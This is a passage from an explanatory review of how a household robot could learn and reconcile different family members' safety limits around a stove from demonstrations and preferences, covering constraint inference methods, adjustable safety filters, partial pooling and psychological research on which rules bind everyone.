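Part of this advantage is automatic, because two separate limits can always be set to the same value and so fit at least as well as one shared limit. A fairer comparison averages over all four candidate limits for each person instead of picking the best, which lowers the ratio to about 210. Allowing for mistakes matters more, because a robot using one shared limit can then treat C's moment as a mistake. With a 5% error rate, the ratio in favor of separate limits is only about 14 to 1 using the best fit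 and 7 to 1 using the average. That is still reasonable evidence that A and C follow different rules, but it depends on a single moment of C's.

### Sorting demonstrations that carry no name

Sometimes the robot can't identify who is supervising, perhaps because the camera shows only a hand. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that sorts unlabelled demonstrations by type and infers a constraint for each type. A type is a group of demonstrators who follow the same constraint, so two parents with the same limit would count as one type.

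The method starts with an untrained policy for each type and then repeats a loop:

1. For each type, the robot runs its current policy in simulation and fits a density, which estimates how often that type is in each state and takes each action there.
2. It compares every recorded demonstration with each density and assigns the whole demonstration to the type that makes it most probable.
3. It updates each type's constraint. Actions in the demonstrations assigned to that type become more permissible, and actions that only the robot's own policy took become less so.
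4. It retrains each type's policy to earn reward under the new constraint, with a bonus for behaving unlike the other types.

The loop ends when the policies reproduce the demonstrations. The bonus in the last step keeps the types from becoming the same. The researchers first rewarded a policy by the estimated probability that its behaviour belonged to the right type, but early in training that estimate is poor and can outweigh the task's reward. They replaced it with a comparison against a few characteristic moments that are likely for one type and unlikely for the rest. For C, such a moment would be continuing while the child is 0.8 m away.

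For the second step, let $p(s,a\mid z)$ be the estimated density for type $z$. If all types are equally likely beforehand, the probability that type $z$ produced demonstration $\xi$ is

$$P(z\mid\xi)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}p(s,a\mid z')}.$$

The products run over every state and action in the demonstration. Earlier methods classified each state-action pair separately. This causes errors because different people often do the same thing in the same state. For example, A, B and C all let the robot cook when the child is at 1.7 m. Qiao and colleagues also justified using the whole trajectory with an earlier theorem that no two policies visit all states and actions with the same long-run frequencies. The full pattern of visits therefore identifies a policy even when single state-action pairs don't.

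Suppose C supervises four moments of cooking, one in each band that C permits, and the robot has already learned A's and C's densities with a 5% error rate. The two moments beyond 1.5 m each favour A by 2 to 1, because A's cooking is concentrated there. A robot that classified each moment separately would assign both to A. The two nearer moments each favour C by about 14 to 1, so the four together favour C by about 51 to 1.

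Whole trajectories can still mislead if the child stays at the far end of the room. All four moments would then favour A, by 16 to 1 in total, even though C was supervising. The density describes what happened while a person was in charge, which in a kitchen depends largely on the child. In their survey, Liu and colleagues class this method among those designed for deterministic environments that the demonstrations fully cover. A four-year-old's movements make the kitchen non-deterministic, and C's one demonstration may cover very little of it.

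### How well the sorting works

Qiao and colleagues first used four seven-by-seven grids, in which each agent took the shortest path that avoided the cells forbidden to its type. Three grids had two types of agent, and the fourth had three. The two comparison methods that did not sort the demonstrations recovered only one constraint, as expected from pooling. The full method found a constraint for each type, and its paths closely resembled the experts'.

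The next experiments used four simulated robots from a standard physics simulator. Each robot had two types, one that moved forwards and one that moved backwards, with opposed limits on position. For the Half-Cheetah and the Ant, for example, one constraint ruled out positions at or below −3 and the other positions at or above 3. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the learned policy broke its type's constraint, with the two types separated by a slash.

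| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting, simple classifier | 100 / 67 | 33 / 67 | 62 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| No sorting, maximum entropy | 100 / 50 | 0 / 67 | 79 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sorting by single state and action | 25 / 93 | 34 / 37 | 73 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Sorting by trajectory, first version of the bonus | 33 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 71 / 34 | 52 / 50 |
| Full method | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 55 / 28 | 31 / 25 |

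The full method has the lowest average for every robot, though it ties with its earlier version on the Ant. Sorting by single actions did better for one Walker type, at 0% against 25%, but that approach failed every time on the other type. The Swimmer and the Walker remain unsolved, possibly because their two position limits were much closer together than those of the other robots (0.01 on either side of zero for the Swimmer). The researchers did not test this explanation.

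These figures come from three random seeds, and the standard deviations for the Swimmer and the Walker are around 20 percentage points, so the differences between the last two rows are uncertain. The large gap between sorting and not sorting is harder to attribute to chance, at least for the Half-Cheetah.

Two robots that run in opposite directions are also about as easy to tell apart as demonstrators could be, whereas limits at a stove are nested, and A and C behave identically most of the time. A small driving test comes closer to the stove case. Using a simulator built from recordings of German motorway traffic, Qiao and colleagues set up one type of car that kept at least 20 m from others and another that kept at least 40 m. The learned policies for the first type always stayed above 20 m, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40 m. They call these results preliminary, and a family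 might not accept a robot that only mostly keeps to a limit. They also list their reliance on virtual environments as a limitation, and none of the demonstrators was a member of a household.

### Few demonstrations per person

C has given one demonstration, and most relatives would probably not give many more. In the simplified record, C's one moment favours a limit of 0.5 m over no limit by only 5 to 4, because the two rules differ only in the nearest band. It would take 14 such moments to push the odds past 20 to 1. A record of C stopping the robot when the child was at 0.4 m would be much stronger evidence, since a person with no limit would have had no reason to stop it. The robot should therefore learn from the stops as well as from the cooking, especially with lenient people.

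The robot could also ask for the demonstrations it lacks, which is more useful once A and C no longer contradict each other in one record. In simulations and on hardware, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* recovered constraints more accurately from a few chosen demonstrations than from random ones. A family would need to stage the requested demonstrations safely, for instance with a doll in place of the child.

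Another way to make up for missing data is to learn from other people first. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train on many related tasks to find a good starting point, called a meta-prior, and then adapt it to a new task from one demonstration. They learn the reward as well as the constraint, so they don't need to assume that the robot already knows what the person wants. For the constraint, the adaptation solves

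$$\eta^{*}=\arg\min_{\eta}\; G(\eta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta-\omega\rVert^{2}.$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the new task's constraint, $G$ measures how badly they account for the new demonstration, and $\omega$ is the starting point. The second term penalises parameters that stray far from $\omega$, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer. (The next section discusses a related idea, partial pooling, within one household.)

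In their first experiment, a drone flew to a goal around an obstacle, with both in a different place each time. After 50 training tasks, the drone received one demonstration for each of ten new tasks. It broke the constraint in 2% of runs, compared with 16% when it learned from the one demonstration alone and 11% when it started from a fit to all the training data together. The researchers measured these rates in a simulator and then put the successful policies on the physical drone.

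Three further experiments with simulated robots resemble a household more closely because each task set a different limit on the same quantity. For the Half-Cheetah, the height limit for its front tip varied between 0.5 and 1.0. The target speed also changed between tasks, so the robot had to infer both from one demonstration. Violation rates were 0 to 4% with the meta-prior and 22 to 28% without one.

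This approach needs far more data than one family could supply, so a manufacturer would have to collect it from other homes. The drone experiment used 2,550 demonstrations for its training tasks, with one per task for adapting and 50 for checking the result. Liu and Zhu also prove a bound on the error, which grows as the new demonstrator's behavior differs more from that of the demonstrators in the training tasks. The bound is therefore weakest for someone with an unusual limit, such as a parent who knows that the child has just learned to climb onto a chair.

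### Guests and mistaken identity

The same problem is harder with a guest, because the robot has no record of them at all. Qiao and colleagues' method fixes the number of types in advance and assigns every demonstration to one of them. In a small test with two real types, allowing for three did no harm. When there were three real types and the method allowed for only two, it got one type's constraint wrong every time, and the violation rate was 33%. If the robot has types only for A, B and C, it will treat a babysitter with a limit of 2 m as a cautious version of A. With a spare type, it could give the babysitter a separate one.

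The robot must also behave safely while it is still learning what the guest wants. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) addresses a related problem. Its method lets the robot break the constraint during training in a simulator but not in the real world, where the robot gradually improves its policy on a new task. The method does not infer limits from demonstrations, so it would not by itself discover the babysitter's 2 m limit. It also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

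Mistaking one person for another does the most harm to the strictest person. If the robot files C's moment at 0.8 m under A's name, A's record has the same problem as a pooled one. The reverse mistake would not change C's limit, because C's rule permits everything A does.

In a robustness test, Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the demonstrations random wrong labels in the first round of training. The method still recovered the separate constraints because it reassigned demonstrations according to behaviour in later rounds. This suggests that it can recover from a bad start, but a robot that regularly confuses two sisters' voices will keep adding wrong labels. Checking each label against behaviour, as this method does, could catch some of these errors but also introduce new ones. If C becomes stricter after a near miss, the robot may conclude that A was supervising and leave C's old limit in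 place.

### Safety filters with an adjustable limit

Once the robot has a limit for each person, its safety filter has to be able to switch between them. These learned limits may not work on a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers both the failure states and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Because the latter depend on how the robot moves, the paper warns against naively transferring a learned constraint between robots with different dynamics. If the family buys a heavier robot that takes longer to stop, A's and C's old limits may both be too small.

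Many safety filters work out the unavoidable part themselves, using a technique called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Suppose the robot is carrying a hot pan, and let $h(s)$ be the distance from the pan to the child minus the limit. The filter computes

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from then on if it does its best, so a negative value means that it can no longer avoid a breach. If A's limit for the pan is 1.5 m and C's is 0.5 m, then changing from C to A lowers $h$ by one metre in every state, and $V$ falls by one metre as well. The robot can compute $V$ once, which is the expensive part, and move the threshold for each person.

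*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for robots with cameras that works on much the same principle. The user supplies a picture of something that must not happen. A learned model scores how similar the robot's situation is to the picture, and the filter intervenes before the similarity passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take images with known positions, label pairs as "too close" according to a chosen distance, and calibrate the score against those labels. In principle, the same images could be used to set separate thresholds for A, B and C by changing only the distance.

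They tested this with a small simulated car and minimum distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. With no retraining between distances, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. But in runs that started where a safe path existed, the car stayed out of the forbidden area only about 88 to 92% of the time. A filter trained for one fixed constraint reached 91%, so most of the shortfall apparently comes from learning the filter from images rather than from making it adjustable.

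When a person used a real robot arm to sweep sweets across a table, the sweets came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. The user can also choose what share of dangerous situations the similarity score may miss, and a smaller share produced wider margins. Two parents could agree on the distance but choose different settings. The calibration guarantee applies only to the similarity score, and the filter's learned estimate of $V$ can add errors. Agrawal and colleagues note that the filter adapts only to pictures like those in its training data.

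Spoken instructions would be easier for most families than pictures. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction such as "keep 0.25 m away from cars" into a template with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance and the maximum speed. The filter then simulates possible movements a short way ahead and blocks those that would break a rule. A and C could each state a number, and the robot could start using it at once. However, the method assumes that the surroundings are static, and because it looks only a short way ahead, it can't formally guarantee lasting safety.

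The template has no field for who gave the instruction. The filter forbids whatever any active rule forbids, so if A's 1.5 m limit and C's 0.5 m limit were both on the list, the robot would follow A's. Feng and colleagues instruct the language model to ask for clarification when instructions conflict, but the model would have to detect that these two conflict.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, work without the template. They train one filter that takes both the camera images and the worded constraint as input, which avoids training a specialised filter for every new constraint. They argue for keeping the filter separate from the robot's policy partly because general-purpose policies can fail to follow safety instructions that were not in their training data. In simulated tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter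 reduced violations, but it transferred only partially to constraints outside its training data.

None of these three filters infers a limit from demonstrations. A household robot would have to combine one of them with a method that does, like that of Qiao and colleagues, and keep a list of each person's limit. If C is alone in the kitchen, the robot can load C's limit. If A walks in while the robot is cooking with the child at 0.8 m, the robot still needs a way to choose between the two stored limits.

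## Can a robot tell shared rules from personal ones?

The robot needs to know whose limit to follow when the child is at 0.8 m, but not at 0.4 m, because A, B and C would all stop it there. If the robot could separate the rules everyone shares from those only some people hold, it could enforce the shared ones whoever is in the kitchen.

The robot has only a handful of demonstrations, from people who may also want different things. When all three avoid something, it has to guess whether they were following a rule or each had reasons of their own. If it knew each person's limits exactly, it could easily find the shared rules, which are whatever all three forbid.

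Two recent methods try to separate shared rules from personal ones. One uses demonstrations, and the other uses people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Both were tested on simulated people. A third approach, partial pooling, is a standard statistical technique, and a short calculation with the stove example shows how it works.

### Looking for what nobody does

The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, called MOCI, sorts unlabelled demonstrations by preference but infers one forbidden set for everyone. It extends Scobee and Sastry's formula by giving each group $g$ its own reward $R_g$:

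$$P(\xi\mid F)=\mathbb{1}_F(\xi)\sum_{g}q_g\,\frac{e^{R_g(\xi)}}{Z_g(F)}.$$

Here $q_g$ is the share of demonstrations that come from group $g$, and $Z_g(F)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one.

MOCI first estimates how likely each demonstration is to have come from each group. It then adjusts each group's preferences to fit the demonstrations that probably belong to it. Next it lists the states that appear in no demonstration and forbids them one at a time, starting with the one that most improves the fit. It stops forbidding states when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. It repeats this cycle until the results settle.

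The researchers tested this on a small grid with patches of grass, rock and water. One simulated traveller liked grass, the other liked rock, and neither could enter the water. MOCI received 20 unlabelled paths, ten from each traveller. It correctly marked the water as forbidden and inferred which terrain each traveller preferred. It also marked as forbidden several harmless cells that neither traveller had visited, the same error that single-expert methods make.

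On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared difference between the true and the inferred constraint was 0.027 for MOCI, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single expert and a known reward. If the true and inferred constraints are both yes or no for each cell, MOCI got less than one of the 25 cells wrong on average, and the better of the two earlier methods got about six wrong.

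The researchers' ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) suggests that grouping is not the main reason for this improvement. They ran MOCI on 50 sets of demonstrations, once with two groups and once with everyone in a single group. The F1 score combines the share of inferred constraints that are real with the share of real constraints that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. MOCI's F1 score was 0.907 with two groups and 0.891 with one, a small difference compared with the standard deviations of 0.129 and 0.155. The constraint error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, so even the version without grouping did far better than the earlier methods.

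This makes sense because the list of unvisited cells is the same however the travellers are grouped. Grouping only helps MOCI estimate which of those cells people would have been expected to visit. MOCI's advantage over the earlier methods may come from learning the rewards instead of taking them as given, but the ablation doesn't test that.

At the stove, if the demonstrations covered every band that each person permits, the nearest band would be the only one in which nobody cooks. MOCI could therefore correctly infer a shared limit of 0.5 m. But it cannot represent a personal constraint. It would have to explain A's stopping the robot at 1.4 m as a preference, like preferring grass to rock, and a robot may trade a preference for something else.

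The researchers call adjusting the threshold arguably the most critical step, because a threshold set too high misses real walls and one set too low turns a cell that people merely disliked into a wall. An engineer must also choose the number of groups in advance. With the wrong number, MOCI may merge two kinds of people into one distorted preference or split one kind into two.

### A shared penalty for unsafe behaviour

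Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Many people each say which of two recorded behaviours they prefer. The learner doesn't know what any of them wants, but it assumes that their reward has two parts:

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

The first part of each person's reward depends on their hidden goals $z$. The second part is the same for everyone, and equals $-K$ if taking action $a$ in state $s$ is unsafe and zero otherwise. Unsafe actions are thus those that carry a large penalty in everybody's reward.

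Lin and Brown first ask what happens if the learner ignores $z$ and fits a single score $\hat u$ to all the comparisons. Their first theorem is reassuring. If trajectories have $L$ steps and

$$K>2L\max_{s,a,z}|r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)|,$$

then with unlimited comparisons $\hat u(\text{safe})>\hat u(\text{unsafe})$ for every safe and every unsafe trajectory. In words, if the penalty for one unsafe step outweighs anything a person could gain from the rest of the trajectory, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and the pooled score does as well. In a ten-step task where no step is worth more than one point either way, a penalty above 20 is enough.

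Their second theorem shows that the pooled score can also absorb one group's personal tastes. It uses the result from Siththaranjan and colleagues that a pooled score ranks options by Borda count. Let $\mathcal T$ be a finite set of trajectories, and take all the pairs that people disagree about. For each such pair, count how many other trajectories people of type $z_k$ rank strictly between the two, and let $N_{\min}$ be the smallest of these counts. If type $z_k$ supplies a share of the data

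$$p(z_k)>\frac{|\mathcal T|-1}{N_{\min}+|\mathcal T|},$$

the pooled score ranks all trajectories exactly as that type does. Everyone else's tastes then have no effect on the ranking.

In the earlier example with three limits, $|\mathcal T|=3$. A and B disagree about 1.5 m and 1.0 m, and A ranks nothing between them, so $N_{\min}=0$ for A and the threshold is two-thirds. A's share of the answers was 9/14, or 64%, which is slightly too low for the theorem to apply, but the Borda count still matched A's order. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for one type to take over. It is also very hard to meet for long lists. With 100 trajectories and $N_{\min}=0$, the theorem guarantees a takeover only if one type's share of the answers is above 99%.

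### Combining skills instead of scores

Because of the second theorem, Lin and Brown advise against simply adding the pooled score to the reward for a new task. An engineer would have to choose how much weight to give the score, and the robot would pick up the majority's goals along with the shared safety rule. Lin and Brown instead have the robot learn skills, which are policies that each behave as one type of user would like.

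To learn the skills, a neural network compresses 16 comparisons by the same person into four numbers that represent that person's goals. The comparisons must be grouped by person, but the person doesn't have to be identified. One version then learns a reward for each setting of the four numbers and a policy that maximises it, while the other learns the policy directly from the comparisons. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step. This policy is trained only to maximise the new task's reward, but every skill it can choose already avoids what all users consider unsafe.

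Lin and Brown prove that if each skill is optimal for its type of user, every combination of skills is safe. For imperfect skills, they prove that the expected number of violations is at most $m\delta/K$, where $m$ is the number of skills the robot uses in a trajectory and $\delta$ is the largest shortfall of any skill from its optimum.

The method was tested in six simulated environments. The table gives each method's safety cost as a fraction of the safety cost when the robot pursues only the task. "Weighted sum" adds the task reward and the pooled score with equal weights.

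| Environment | Users differ in | Shared rule | Weighted sum | Skills through a reward | Skills learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | target location | keep out of hazards | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.069 |
| Run | speed | stay between two lines | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Circle | speed around a circle | stay between two lines | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ant | direction | speed limit | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
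| Swimmer | direction | speed limit | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Half-Cheetah | direction | speed limit | 0.107 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The paper's text gives the average cost of the skill methods as 0.01 to 0.02, slightly lower than its table supports. Both versions greatly reduce violations compared with ignoring safety. They earned 93% and 92% of the task reward of a comparison method that knew the true safety rule, while the weighted sum earned 82%.

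Reach is the least convincing case, because one of the two skill methods broke the rule more often there than the weighted sum did. It is also the case most like a kitchen, since the hazards are in different places each time.

In a further test, one type of user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Lin and Brown report that their method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, but the largest change in their detailed results is about 0.025, a rise from 0.017 to 0.042 in the average cost of the skills learned directly. That is still small in absolute terms, and much of it came from the Half-Cheetah. For the weighted sum, average reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. These figures are averages over ten weights, including some that nearly ignore the pooled score, so an engineer who chose the weight well could do better.

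The first theorem also doesn't cover the experiments. It requires a penalty above 32 even for the shortest comparisons, which had 16 steps worth up to one point each. The experiments used a penalty of 10, because larger ones made it hard for the simulated robots to explore. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the good results, which are experimental. They also depend on clean data, since randomly reversing some of the answers made the robot less safe while hardly affecting its task performance. Lin and Brown generated all the answers from reward functions and say it is an open question whether real people's answers have the structure they assume.

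In the family's kitchen, the robot might have one skill for cooking the way A likes and another for cooking the way C likes. Both skills stop when the child is within half a metre, so any mixture of them will too. At 0.8 m, though, the robot would switch to C's skill whenever that finished dinner sooner, even with A in charge. The method therefore preserves the rule A and C share but lets the robot choose between their personal ones.

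An appendix to the paper makes this explicit for people who agree on what is dangerous but not on how much of it to accept. Suppose that each person $z$ tolerates a total cost of at most $\zeta_z$. The rule that everyone shares is then

$$\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le\max_z\zeta_z,$$

which is the limit of the most tolerant person. If C accepts 30 seconds of cooking with the child close by and A accepts none, the shared rule is 30 seconds.

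A robot that switches between skills can still exceed this limit. In Lin and Brown's example, one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another does so at the second. Each skill stays within a limit of 1, but a robot that uses the first skill for the first step and the second skill for the second incurs a total cost of 2. Making the robot stay with one skill for longer prevents this but leaves it less flexible.

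### Partial pooling

Partial pooling lets a rule be partly shared and partly personal. It estimates a limit for each person but draws each estimate towards a group average, more strongly when the person has given few demonstrations. A robot with only one demonstration from C would base its estimate of C's limit partly on the group average.

The calculation needs slightly different assumptions from the earlier ones, in which the robot only recorded distance bands. Suppose now that each demonstration gives a reading, in metres, of where the person draws the line. Readings from one person scatter around that person's true limit in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, because people are sometimes a little early or late. The true limits of different people scatter around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If person $i$ has given $n_i$ readings with a mean of $\bar y_i$,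 the best estimate of that person's limit is

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{n_i\bar y_i+k\mu}{n_i+k},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The number $k$ says how many demonstrations the group average is worth. Assume that data from other homes give an average of 1.2 m, and that demonstrations vary as much as people do, so that $k=1$. A's nine readings average 1.5 m, B's four average 1.0 m and C's only reading is 0.5 m. The estimates are then

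$$\text{A: }\frac{9(1.5)+1.2}{10}=1.47,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{4(1.0)+1.2}{5}=1.04,\qquad \text{C: }\frac{0.5+1.2}{2}=0.85.$$

A's limit hardly moves, while C's moves halfway to the average. A robot that pooled all the readings would have one limit for all three people, and one that kept entirely separate records would use C's single reading without adjusting it.

The result for C depends heavily on $k$, which is $1/4$ when people are consistent ($\sigma$ is half of $\tau$) and $4$ when $\sigma$ is twice $\tau$.

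| Person | Own average | Estimate with $k=1/4$ | Estimate with $k=1$ | Estimate with $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 m | 1.49 m | 1.47 m | 1.41 m |
| B | 1.00 m | 1.01 m | 1.04 m | 1.10 m |
| C | 0.50 m | 0.64 m | 0.85 m | 1.06 m |

The pull towards the average makes the robot more cautious than C requires, but it would make the robot less cautious than a strict person requires. If the babysitter, whose limit is 2 m, gives one demonstration, the estimate with $k=1$ is 1.6 m, and the robot would let the child come 40 cm closer than the babysitter allows. One remedy is for the robot to use the cautious end of the range of plausible limits. If both standard deviations are 0.3 m, the 95% range for the babysitter runs from about 1.2 to 2.0 m, so using the upper end would respect the babysitter's limit. However, the robot would also use a limit of about 1.3 m for C until C had given more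 demonstrations, which C would probably find annoying.

The spread $\tau$ also helps identify which limits people share. If everyone's limit is nearly the same, such as never handing a small child a knife, $\tau$ is close to zero and the robot can treat the limit as shared. A model with another level could estimate two spreads, one between homes and one between the members of a home. A limit that varies between homes but hardly within them looks like a household rule, while one that varies within homes looks personal.

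One family has too few people to estimate these spreads reliably. If three people set limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, the standard deviation is 0.5 m, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.26 to 3.1 m. The robot would need data from many homes.

It is also unclear how much the household level would contribute. If household members' limits at the stove were as weakly correlated as the parents' answers in the ramp and picture studies (about 0.04 and 0.26), knowing that A is 30 cm stricter than average should raise the robot's first guess about another member by 1 to 8 cm. For a new member of the household, the average over other homes would then be nearly as good a first guess as the family's own average.

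These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. Lin and Brown mention hierarchical models, a family that includes partial pooling, as a possible way to handle larger and more varied groups of users, but leave them to future work.

### Different goals or different constraints?

MOCI and the method of Lin and Brown both assume that people share a constraint but have different goals. Qiao and colleagues' method instead assumes one known reward and several constraints. Liu and colleagues' survey treats these as separate problems, so a researcher has to decide which one applies before the learning starts, even though one family's record may fit both.

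Take A's nine moments of cooking, all with the child beyond 1.5 m. One explanation is that A has a limit of 1.5 m and is indifferent between the two bands beyond it. Each band then has a probability of 1/2. Another is that A shares the family's limit of 0.5 m and merely dislikes cooking while the child is between 0.5 and 1.5 m away, by $w$ points of reward per moment. Under the usual model of approximately rational choice (with $\beta=1$), each of the two farthest bands then has a probability of

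$$\frac{1}{2+2e^{-w}}.$$

A's nine moments are 94% as probable under the dislike as under the limit if $w=5$, and 99.96% as probable if $w=10$. More demonstrations of the same kind could rule out a mild dislike, but not a strong enough one.

The difference between the two explanations matters once the robot does something new. Suppose it is making caramel, the child is at 0.8 m, and letting the caramel burn would lose 8 points. The robot must stop if A has a limit, but it should stir for one more moment and save the caramel if A has a dislike worth 5 points. If the robot assumes a dislike when A actually has a limit, it will break a rule that A regards as absolute, even though its evidence fits that rule perfectly.

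In the same example, if A lets the caramel burn, the dislike must be worth more than 8 points. Each demonstration in which someone gives up something valuable raises this minimum, until the dislike is in practice a constraint. The condition on $K$ in Lin and Brown's first theorem expresses a similar idea. So the robot learns more from people who give something up to stop than from people who lose nothing by stopping. A family shouldn't arrange such a test with a real child, but the robot could ask A, "Would you want me to stop even if dinner burned?"

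Methods can also assume which rules are shared. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Jang and colleagues that starts with a list of features relevant to the task, explains as much of the behaviour as it can with them, and treats the rest as a constraint that carries over to other tasks. If the list included "dinner on time" but not "a quiet kitchen", and A just liked cooking without a child nearby, the robot would mistake A's preference for quiet for a safety rule.

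Choosing a different division into shared and personal parts can leave the data exactly as they were. For any function $g(s,a)$,

$$r_{\text{user}}+r_{\text{share}}=(r_{\text{user}}-g)+(r_{\text{share}}+g),$$

so one can move anything from everybody's personal part into the shared part without changing a single preference. If the whole family hates the smell of fried fish, that dislike could sit in either. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the division is not unique, and define the shared part as safety by assumption.

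Demonstrations leave some constraints undecided even when the robot knows everyone's goals. Kim and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Chou and colleagues analyse which part of a constraint can be learned from safe demonstrations, and their method aims to recover a guaranteed subset of that constraint. A household robot could treat only the part it can establish as known and ask about the rest, though such guarantees depend on every demonstration being safe.

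### Why agreement doesn't prove safety

Even if the robot correctly identifies something that A, B and C never do, they may not be avoiding it for safety. Perhaps nobody uses the back left burner because its knob is stiff, or everyone shuts the kitchen door because of a draught. Three people who live together work around the same stiff knob, so their demonstrations are not three independent pieces of evidence that the burner is dangerous. MOCI's false constraints arose in much the same way, in cells that neither traveller had a reason to cross.

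Data from other homes would expose many of these habits, because other families have different knobs. It would also help the robot tell a household rule from a universal one, which it can't do with data from a single home, where everybody obeys both.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A family may agree on something unsafe, and more data from that family won't reveal the problem. Many of the refugee households surveyed in Lebanon, for example, could not keep children out of the cooking area. A robot that learned in one of those homes might see every adult cook with a child nearby and conclude that no one had a limit on how close children could be. The adults wouldn't necessarily think this was safe. They might have only one room, and those households did report more burns.

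The guarantees in this literature don't protect against shared mistakes. Lin and Brown's first theorem ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour as the users define it. If none of them objects to carrying hot oil past a toddler, the pooled score need not penalise it. Kim and colleagues aim for a robot that is about as safe as its teachers, so it could be unsafe if they are careless. Adding more people doesn't solve this, since a dangerous habit can be common in many homes.

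Even in a family where most people are careful, the shared rule can be too weak. A and B both keep the child outside the zone that fire-safety advice recommends, but the only limit that A, B and C all respect is C's half metre, which lets the child into that zone. The robot could infer this shared limit correctly and still need a stricter one from outside the household. The family's demonstrations can't determine which rules should be imposed from outside, because that depends on what people ought to do.

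## Which safety rules should bind everyone?

A family's agreement doesn't justify a rule, because a whole family can be careless, and one member's objection doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Holding C to a distance that C finds excessive requires a reason that applies to C whatever C wants. Psychologists have studied which reasons people accept for which rules. Their findings are a useful starting point, although they can't show that people are right.

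### How people sort rules

Social domain theory, which Elliot Turiel developed and Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana extended, divides rules by the kind of reason behind them. Moral rules concern harm, welfare, rights and fairness. Conventional rules, such as how to address a teacher, keep social life orderly but could have been different. Personal matters, such as a choice of friends, are for the individual to decide. Prudential matters involve risks to a person's own safety or health.

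To find out whether a rule is moral or conventional, researchers ask whether breaking it would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. Three-year-olds consider hitting wrong even if parents and teachers permit it, for reasons such as "because it hurts", according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, which refers to more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgments. But they think it is fine to call a teacher by first name if the teacher agrees. Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*, put similar questions to 87 children and adolescents. At every age, participants were less willing to accept a breach of a moral rule than a breach of a conventional one when an authority figure had allowed both.

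A universal safety rule would have to be like the rule against hitting, which a parent's permission doesn't cancel. Many household rules are more like rules about how to address people, which bind people in one home because that home adopted them.

The same hazard can fall into different domains depending on who is at risk. If C leans over a lit burner, that is a prudential matter for C. It becomes a moral matter if C has the robot keep cooking while the child stands beside the burner, because C is exposing someone else to harm. C's wish to teach the child to cook adds a question about upbringing. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes how people can weigh several domains at once from a young age, so they can reason about mixed cases like this one, but the theory does not specify how much weight each domain should get.

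Researchers have also asked who may set the rules. In the United States, parents and adolescents agree that parents may regulate moral, conventional and prudential issues and that adolescents should have some control over personal ones, according to a summary in *High school and university students' reasoning about decision-making autonomy and parental authority*. Smetana says in a University of Rochester article that teenagers generally grant parents a say over hitting or illegal drugs "whether or not they go along with it".

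Most of the quarrels are about where the personal domain ends. Teenagers told Smetana that their room was their own business, and parents disagreed. *Adolescents' and parents' changing conceptions of parental authority* (Smetana, Crean and Campione-Barr, 2005) likewise reports that both sides accept some parental regulation but disagree about how much freedom adolescents should have.

Parents also differ from one another. In *Parenting Styles and Conceptions of Parental Authority during Adolescence*, 110 mostly white, middle-class American adolescents, 108 mothers and 92 fathers judged 24 hypothetical issues. Parents with different parenting styles set different limits on their own authority. Two parents could therefore disagree about whether a matter is theirs to regulate at all, as well as about how strict to be.

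These studies concern parents' authority over their children, and none of them involved a robot. They don't support giving A authority over C's own risks if both are adults. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also disputes the sorting, arguing that people do not all put the same issue in the same domain. Its example is abortion, which some regard as a private decision and others as a moral wrong. People could disagree in a similar way about a child helping at the stove, which some would see as a hazard and others as an ordinary part of growing up.

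### Five tests for a universal rule

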